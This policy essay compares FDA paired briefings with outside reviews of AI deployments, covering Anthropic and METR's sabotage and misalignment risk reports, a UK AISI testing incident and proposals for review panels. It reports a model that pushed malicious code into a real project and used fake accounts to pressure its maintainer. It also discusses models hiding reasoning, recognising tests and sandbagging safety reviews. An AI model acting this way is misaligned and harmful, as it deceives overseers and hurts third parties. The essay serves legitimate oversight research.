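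Some system cards include a short outside assessment. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

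For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card (METR, 2026).

These summaries have the best timing of any outside review described here, because METR did the work before deployment. They are also among the least detailed, and Anthropic's right to edit METR's text has no equivalent in the FDA's combined cancer documents.

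### The 2025 pilot

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial run of a fuller kind of report, on whether its models might sabotage people's work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

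The report covered nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or secretly doing poor work on safety research. Anthropic argued against all nine with three general claims about Claude Opus 4. It said the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

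METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded the reasoning and evidence for each claim. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, the assessment of all nine routes and the first general claim, and "mostly" agreed with the other two general claims. It listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, none serious enough to change the conclusion.

Anthropic and METR mainly disagreed about what a model's written reasoning can reveal. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not plan a lasting deception without leaving signs of it in the text it writes while working through a problem. METR replied that training might have made concealment a habit that needed no written planning. The model might also have learned to recognize safety tests without writing that it had, which would make good behavior on those tests weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR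 still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

One of METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training. If developers penalize a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them while still having them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

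That exchange shows the value of an outside reviewer, but also how much METR depended on Anthropic. FDA staff found the flaws in Capricor's analysis of deramiocel by rerunning it on the patients' data. METR had an unredacted report, an internal review and written answers to its questions, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into training Opus 4 than earlier models. To check for inconsistencies, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished.

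The two sides also settled many of their differences in private. Anthropic sent METR a draft on August 20, and both documents went through several revisions over the next two months. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The final version listed fewer, and some of those were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more issues than the drop in the total. The exchange improved the report, but readers of the published documents saw less disagreement than there had been.

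METR disclosed the earlier count and the mistake about training, so a careful reader could find both. It also examined Anthropic's redactions to the public report and judged them reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned the growth in computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication to protect confidential information and made no changes.

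### The August 2026 risk report

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing risk reports regularly. The August report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed that one of its safety classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, which a company writing purely to persuade might have left out.

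Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things undetected. Several concern the models' goals, including the claim that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. Anthropic also included a review of the argument by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model.

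METR published its own review on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

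The two sides agreed on the rating but disagreed about why it was right, which matters more for the next model than for this one. If good safeguards and training keep the risk low, they may do the same for a somewhat more capable successor, but if the risk is low mainly because the model's capability is limited, the argument weakens with every improvement. The argument from limited capability had already weakened somewhat in a year. In 2025 METR could agree that Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of work, but in June 2026 it could not establish what Mythos 5 was unable to do using its hardest software tasks.

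A concordance study like those done on FDA panels would count this as agreement. A deployment panel would need to know the reasons, which it could learn only from the second document.

METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public learned of this unfavorable evidence only because METR mentioned it. The usual worry about trade secrets is the opposite, that a company will ask the public to trust favorable evidence it won't show.

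The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but a reviewer who knows the company can stop publication may write more cautiously from the start.

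The timing was worse than in 2025, when the report and the review at least came out together. METR published its review of the July models more than nine weeks after Anthropic's report. By then METR had already published its summary of Mythos 5.1, so the review could not have informed the decision to deploy either model.

### More access and more redactions

The reviews of a different section, on whether AI might speed up research and development dangerously fast, show more open disagreement. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one, and an appendix on how they differed. Readers could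 therefore see METR's objections to Anthropic's original argument, which the 2025 arrangement mostly prevented.

In October Anthropic gave METR much more access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools and systems comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

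METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, returned to the question of automated research and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

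It is much better to ask a panel whether a model has crossed a threshold than whether risk is "low." A threshold has a written definition that a model either meets or doesn't, while two people can use "low" for different probabilities without noticing. The dispute is about as close as AI companies and reviewers have come to an FDA voting question.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public can't see a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

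Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. The FDA's situation is different, because a competitor gains little by reading a summary of someone else's trial. But readers have to trust METR, which acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Voting members of an FDA panel don't have to rely on someone else's reading of the evidence in this way, because they receive unredacted documents.

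*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that readers should not trust METR, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

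METR's criticism of the 2026 reports is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, but an unconnected reviewer might still have been harsher. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. METR can publish a finding that a threshold may have been crossed, but Anthropic decides how to respond and whether METR keeps its access.

METR also writes risk assessments that do not start from a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach is closer to that of FDA staff, who choose the issues themselves. A reviewer who goes through a company's report claim by claim can more easily overlook a danger that the company never mentioned.

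### Two accounts of one incident

On October 23, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and Anthropic published separate explanations of the same event. The institute had been testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. In some runs, the models acted against real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

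UK AISI reported in August that it had run the challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions of this kind in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. That is about one run in five, compared with one in 79 for all the other models combined.

The two authors, Anthropic and the institute, each had a reason to blame the other. Anthropic had trained the model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had designed the test, deliberately connected it to the internet, turned off the model's cyber safeguards and not told the models to stay offline. This is closer to the opposed interests in Milgrom and Roberts's theory than anything in the METR reviews.

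Neither side made much use of the opportunity. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI accepted that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and described work to make its own more secure. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." It had already said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this incident and some earlier ones reflected poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

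The hardest question was whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. A model that believed it was in a simulation would have made a factual error, which is less alarming than knowingly attacking a stranger. The institute tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unconnected person did not lower the rate of attacks.

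These results make an innocent mistake less plausible and fit Anthropic's diagnosis of motivated reasoning. They are not conclusive, because the experiments were themselves simulations and the model may have noticed that.

The institute could test the explanation because it could run the model again. An FDA reviewer who suspects a drug harms a group of patients usually has to ask the sponsor for another trial, which may take years. An independent reviewer with access to an AI model can often produce the missing evidence in days, and so can contribute more than a critique of the developer's data.

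Anthropic's account, by contrast, relied heavily on the original records. It examined the most serious run in detail and described the other eight. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but differed on why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been better at noticing tests. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often and also said more often that they were being tested, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

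Someone deciding whether to deploy a newer model would want to know about that disagreement. The better results would be a good reason to go ahead if training had fixed the problem, but they would be little evidence of how the models would behave in real use if the models had only become better at spotting tests. A reader of only one account might not have realized how much the decision depended on which explanation was right.

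But nobody had asked the two organizations the same question before a decision. They were explaining something that had already happened to any interested reader.

### OpenAI's internal reviews and the UK test results

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, has gone further in formalizing its own decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff to the public. The company has also introduced safety cases to support these decisions. The new process followed a pause from September 20 to October 1, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access.

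Reviewing a model before staff can use it is a useful addition. Drug regulation has no close equivalent to a product that might cause serious harm inside the company's own laboratory, and most public debate about deployment concerns the later release to customers. OpenAI's process requires someone to read the safety case and decide whether the model proceeds, but it doesn't include a second account from someone outside the company.

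*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published by the UK institute on December 1, is the nearest thing to a paired briefing. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run that finished. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

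A company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product, so the confirmation is less surprising than it would be if OpenAI had called the models harmless. The task was also easier because the test had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

More importantly, the institute and OpenAI's internal reviewers were answering different questions. The institute turned the safeguards off to find out what the models could do, so its results do not show what users can do with the safeguards on, which is what a release decision depends on. The institute also published its results too late to inform the public at release. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, on November 17. OpenAI may have seen the institute's findings before publication, but the public had no independent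 account to read when the model came out.

### What the law requires

No current law in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to put its safety argument and an independent review before a panel. The EU comes closest with its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary but which developers can use to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for an evaluator and can't find one.

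Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it. They include any available reports from the outside evaluators, or explain why there were none. The AI Office can therefore receive both the developer's account of a model and an outside evaluation of it. But it does not have to approve the model before release, and the developer need not publish the full report. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026.

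California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models when they deploy them. They must describe how far they involved outside evaluators, but they do not have to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely and also does not require an independent review before deployment.

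The US federal arrangement gives the government more practical influence and the public less information. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which federal officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

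This is the only one of these arrangements in which an outside reader has stopped a deployment. But according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell what evidence officials receive, what question they try to answer, or whether anyone independent assesses the evidence.

### The pairs side by side

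The FDA's practice is an imperfect standard. The sponsor sometimes has to guess the question the committee will be asked. Company fees pay for much of the agency's drug review, so its reviewers' funding is only partly independent. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and Anthropic did not pay for METR's review of Mythos 5.1. The British government funds the UK institute.

| Pair | Same evidence? | Same question? | Written before the decision? | Independent funding? | Named reader who must decide? | Published? |
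| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA and sponsor briefing documents | Yes, including patient data | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes: the panel votes, then the FDA decides | Yes, with limited redactions |
| Anthropic and METR, 2025 pilot | Mostly, but METR could not verify all of it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, together, with small redactions |
| Anthropic and METR on misalignment, 2026 | Only what was in the internal report | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, nine weeks apart |
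| Anthropic and METR on automated research, November 2026 | Largely, through high access | Yes | No | Yes | No | Conclusions yes, most key evidence no |
| UK institute and Anthropic on the July incident | Same runs, different follow-up work | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Yes, on the same day |
| OpenAI's review and the UK institute's cyber tests | No | Only on capability | Not publicly | Yes | Only inside OpenAI | Test results and a description of OpenAI's process |

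## Could a developer and an independent reviewer brief an AI deployment panel in the same way?

The documents would be the easy part to copy. Developers already write safety cases, and an outside reviewer with enough access could write a separate account of the same evidence. But AI still lacks some things that make the FDA's documents useful, especially trial endpoints that both sides accept in advance and an agency with clear legal power to refuse a product.

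### Proposals for a second document

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) came closest to proposing a paired briefing for AI. They suggested that regulators read a developer's safety case alongside a "risk case," in which outside experts set out how the system could cause a catastrophe. They wrote that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. They cited an analysis of an RAF Nimrod crash in which the author argued for replacing safety cases with risk cases, so that evaluators would concentrate on what could fail.

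Ideally, the two teams would answer each other several times and then argue in person, as at an FDA advisory committee. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues limited the comparison to four features of those committees: outside experts, public participation, public records of nonsensitive discussions, and a formal vote.

Unlike an FDA reviewer, whoever writes a risk case has to argue one side. A committed opponent may search harder for flaws, but panel members would struggle to tell a serious danger from one raised only because the role required it. An FDA reviewer's objection is more informative because the reviewer was free to agree with the sponsor. An AI panel would probably do better with a reviewer who must list every serious danger but can conclude that the developer has dealt with each one.

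Safety cases have become more popular since 2024. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both referred to this line of work when they included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The second document, the independent review, now appears in policy proposals too. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. This would require every frontier developer to have an arrangement like the one Anthropic already has with METR.

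Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has the most detailed procedure. It would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed private assessor would report on each company's safety practices at least every six months and send the report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would have seven days to judge whether those fixes were enough. The company would then file its response with the department by day 30.

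This exchange gives both sides a chance to reply in writing, which a drug sponsor doesn't get. But the assessor would report on a schedule instead of before each release. The bill also provides for expert panels, but they would advise on licensing the assessors, not on whether a model is safe.

### Proposals for a power to refuse

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) asked what regulators of foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) could learn from the FDA. After interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature, the institute recommended requiring developers to prove their models safe before selling them. Its reservations were that high compliance costs could favor large companies, that the FDA's methods suit products with narrow uses, and that regulators might rely too much on industry experts. The report overstates the power of FDA advisory committees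 when it says they sometimes decide on approval.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require Department of Energy testing before an AI model's release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block a model after third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. He had earlier favored transparency rules alone, because laws written before the risks were clear might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

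Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a federally supervised, industry-funded standards body modeled on Wall Street's private regulator, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* called this a reasonable type of institution but said the plan left much undefined.

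| Proposal | Who assesses the model or company | Who could stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | A regulator, with third-party auditors | The regulator |
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Outside experts, who write a risk case | Whoever evaluates both cases |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | The Department of Energy | The government, if a developer skips the tests |
| Amodei, 2026 | A federal agency or authorized private evaluators | The government |
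| Hassabis, 2026 | An industry-funded standards body | Nobody at first; review later becomes compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Licensed private assessors | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define FDA-style regulation as required testing combined with a veto, and argue that the two powers reinforce each other. The FDA can set demanding rules for trials because a company can't sell a drug without the results. They found that AI met few of the conditions that make this approach work for drugs. They judged the greatest obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

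Carpenter and Ezell said they had not shown an AI version to be impossible. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop, and under the first federal drug law, in 1906, officials could inspect medicines and remove them only after they were on sale. AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them, but Carpenter and Ezell noted that the worst harms might arrive before the regulators had learned enough.

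### Who would write the second document, and who would pay?

An AI developer that hires its own reviewer can choose a friendlier one. Company fees also pay for much of the FDA's review work, but the reviewers are agency staff, and a company can't take its fees to another agency.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several protections for private auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, and auditors would disclose their financial relationships. The paper also calls for urgent research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already suggested one option, which is for developers to pay mandatory fees to the regulator.

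A simple solution would be to have every developer pay into a common fund and the panel's staff assign the reviewer. This goes further than Anthropic's proposal, in which the developer hires the evaluator. It would also keep reviewers from losing the next contract for being harsh.

The shortage of qualified reviewers is a stronger objection. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that the US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million, and describes that as too small for systematic reviews. By comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute put the revenue of Britain's civil aviation regulator at £140 million and its staff at more than 1,000.

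The number of cases would be manageable, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. If each developer brought four major models a year, there would be 20 panels, about half the number of advisory committee meetings the FDA held in 2024. That many reviews could be funded, but it is harder to find people who can investigate frontier models and have no close ties to the companies that make them.

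### What evidence would the reviewer need?

FDA staff could challenge Capricor's results for deramiocel because they had the patients' data and the dated analysis plans. An AI reviewer would need equivalents of both:

| What an FDA reviewer can examine | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- |
| Data on individual patients | Full transcripts of test runs, including failed and abandoned ones |
| Trial protocols and dated analysis plans | Dated test plans and a log of every major test |
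| Manufacturing records and site inspections | Training records, security records and staff interviews |
| Samples of the product | The model itself, with and without its safeguards |

AI has the advantage in the last row, because a reviewer can run new tests on a model in days. AI is furthest behind in the second row. Companies must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, so the agency knows about the trials and sees their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, but an AI developer can run an evaluation without any outsider ever knowing about it.

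Developers could fix much of this with little extra work by filing the plan for each major safety test with the reviewer before running it. They could still experiment in secret, but they could not present a lucky result as the outcome of a planned test.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how little the auditor has to take on trust. At level one, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level two, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. Only at level four could an auditor rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues say levels three and four are not yet feasible. The independent reviewer's briefing should therefore state the level of its audit, because "we found no evidence of sabotage" means much less at level one than at level four. The FRONTIER Act would give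 assessors access to unredacted material and require them to report any significant limits on what they saw.

### Who would write the question?

A drug panel can vote on whether a treatment works because the sponsor and the FDA have usually agreed in advance on what to measure. They also know many of the harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give liver damage as an example, since doctors have long had ways to detect it and estimate its likelihood. With AI, the worst harms may be ones nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

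Even a well-designed AI test can give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote much more often than an earlier model that it might be in a test, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this limited what its tests could show. This problem doesn't arise when a clinical trial measures liver function, because being in a trial doesn't make a patient's liver work better.

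A panel also can't measure the risk of catastrophe directly. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of the highest acceptable chance that a system causes a catastrophe during its deployment. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each trial would have to be an entire deployment, which makes running 3,000 of them impossible in practice.

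These are good reasons not to ask a panel whether a model is "safe," but the panel could still vote on narrower questions. A safety case breaks the claim that a model is safe into smaller claims, some of which are testable. A panel could vote on whether a monitoring system catches a certain share of attacks, or whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The developer and reviewer would agree on the test and the pass mark before seeing any results. The panel would still have to judge how much it could infer from a passed test about dangers the test didn't cover.

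FDA staff write both their own briefing document and the voting questions, and an AI panel shouldn't copy that arrangement. The panel's chair and staff could write the question, let both sides comment on it, and settle the wording before either document is due. This would also prevent a developer from preparing its case for a different question from the one the panel receives, as happened to Replimune.

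### Who would sit on the panel, and who would decide?

Panel members would need to understand security, statistics and the evaluation of AI models, and the panel would need specialists in fields such as biology when a model raises risks there. As on FDA panels, standing members could work with temporary experts. People from the developer or its competitors shouldn't vote. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted a role for the people a technology affects, possibly through citizens' panels or juries. Their views would be most useful on how much risk to accept, because technical experts have no special authority on that question.

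Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies might leave too few experts. An AI panel could instead handle conflicts of interest as the FDA does, with disclosure, recusals and occasional waivers.

A panel with no effect on the decision could do harm. A developer could hold a hearing, publish both briefing documents, and release the model after the panel voted against it, while telling customers that independent experts had reviewed it. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related criticism of OpenAI's plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weaker if CAISI had less capacity to test.

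FDA panels don't have a veto either, but they advise an agency that does. Ideally, an AI panel would advise a government body that could refuse or restrict a release. Amodei wants a federal agency to have that power immediately, while Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A panel would rarely find strong enough evidence of such a risk before release.

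The opposite danger is that a government abuses its veto. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that politicians dislike, and that the risk is especially high for a product that people use to express themselves. Amodei accepts that protection against favoritism is needed and would limit the veto to the four named risks. A paired briefing could help, because officials who blocked a model that both documents and the panel had supported would have to explain themselves in public. Officials could still block the model, though, and a government that appointed the panel could avoid the embarrassment by choosing compliant members.

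Until there is such an agency, a developer could set up a voluntary panel. For the panel to be more than a show, the developer would have to promise not to release the model before the vote, to publish the result whatever it is, and to explain in writing any decision to go against it. A developer that won't accept those terms probably shouldn't get the panel's endorsement.

### What would the public see?

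The FDA publishes most of what its panels read, but an AI panel might need to know exactly how a model helped someone make a weapon, and publishing that would help other people make one. Publishing details of training methods could also help competitors build more dangerous models.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The public version would have to describe what kind of material was removed and justify the removal, and federal or state officials could challenge redactions they thought went too far.

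Panel members would need the unredacted documents, and therefore security clearances or strict confidentiality agreements. The FDA's practice of keeping confidential material out of open sessions wouldn't work if the most important evidence was confidential. The panel could discuss that evidence in a closed session first, then vote in public. Each member could say whether the confidential evidence had changed their vote, without revealing what it was. Outsiders would still have to take some of the decision on trust, but they would know how many votes that evidence had changed.

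### Is there time, and what happens when the model changes?

The FDA's timetable starts 55 business days, or 11 weeks, before the meeting. That is a long delay for a company that releases a new model every few months, and Hassabis's proposal allows no more than 30 days.

The FDA can move faster when it already knows the product. Replimune's final application for RP1 arrived only 58 days before the panel met, but staff had already examined two earlier versions. An AI reviewer with permanent access to a company could likewise study a model during training, then concentrate on what had changed since the previous model. The panel could also meet only for models that cross an agreed danger threshold or will have much more freedom to act, rather than for every release.

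When the panel should meet also depends on which deployment matters most. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever being released to the public, so for the most dangerous models, the panel should meet before the company uses them widely in-house.

Approval raises another problem because a model changes over time. Developers retrain it, customers connect it to new tools, and users find ways around its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Carpenter and Ezell note that the companies deploying a model may not be the ones that built it, and may lack the information to test their own changes.

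The FDA already has a partial answer for medical software. A company can agree with the agency on a "change control plan" that lists which updates it may make without new approval, the Ada Lovelace Institute explains. For an AI model, the plan might allow bug fixes and stronger safeguards but require another review before the model can work unattended for longer or control new kinds of equipment. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would need a separate decision because the company couldn't recall them afterward.

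The panel's advice should therefore cover a particular model with particular safeguards and uses, and lapse when those change. Clymer and colleagues would have auditors keep checking the safety case after release and revoke approval if new evidence undermined it. The FRONTIER Act would give an assessor seven days to report that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. Somebody has to enforce such conditions, and the FDA's record suggests this is difficult. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

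### What if AI writes the documents?

AI could help a small review team read thousands of transcripts in time for a panel, but it could also make the developer's and reviewer's briefing documents less independent than they look.

Suppose the developer and the reviewer each use an AI system to look for flaws, and each system has a 20% chance of missing a given flaw. If the systems make unrelated mistakes, the chance that both miss it is 20% × 20%, or 4%. But if the second system misses 70% of the flaws that the first one misses, because they learned from similar data, the chance is 20% × 70%, or 14%. If the developer and the reviewer use the same model, the chance could be close to 20%, and the panel would find the agreement between their documents reassuring. Panel members could also share a mistake, and be reassured by their own agreement, if they all asked one AI system to summarize the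 documents.

These percentages are only an illustration. Models from different companies may also share more mistakes than one would expect, because they are trained on much of the same text.

A different risk is that an AI system could deliberately do a poor job of a safety review without disclosing it, and the people relying on its work might not notice. If a search of the transcripts finds nothing, the report can contain the same sentence whether the search was thorough or half-hearted.

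Clymer and colleagues set two conditions for relying on an AI adviser's judgment that another system is safe. The adviser must be at least as reliable as human decision makers, and it must consistently give its best judgment. A developer would need separate evidence for both, and can't use the reviewed model's claims about itself as that evidence.

AI can still do much of the work if people divide it sensibly:

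| Part of the reviewer's job | AI help | Separate access to the data? | What people must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizing facts that both sides accept | Any model | No | Check the summary |
| Searching transcripts for misbehavior | Models from at least two other developers | Yes, to the original files | Read a random sample, including runs that the models cleared |
| Rerunning the developer's analysis | A model from another developer | Yes | Choose the method and check the code |
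| Listing the main dangers | Only after people have made their own list | Yes | Write the first list |
| Judging how serious the dangers are | Editing only | No | Write and sign the conclusions |

The reviewer could also plant known examples of misbehavior in the transcripts and count how many the AI finds. Finding few would show that its search is poor, but finding most would prove little if the AI could recognize them as planted. The developer and the reviewer should each disclose which models helped with which parts of their documents. The FRONTIER Act would require the lead assessor to sign a statement that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important, which would give the assessor a strong reason to check anything an AI wrote.

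### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. A developer wants to let business customers run its new model, Tern 4, unattended for up to 24 hours with internet access. Tern 4 can break into poorly defended computer networks, so the developer relies on a monitor, a second AI system that reads each command before it runs and blocks harmful ones. A federal agency, which can refuse the release, asks a panel for advice.

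| Days before planned release | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 90 | Developer and reviewer agree on the main test, the pass mark and how to count results |
| 42 | Developer stops changing Tern 4 and gives the reviewer full access; panel staff fix the voting question |
| 35 | Reviewer files its own list of dangers, before seeing the developer's document |
| 28 | Developer submits its safety case |
| 17 | Reviewer submits its document |
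| 14 | Developer submits a reply of up to three pages |
| 13 | Panel members receive all three documents without redactions |
| 8 | Panel staff publish the redacted versions |
| 3 | Panel meets and votes |
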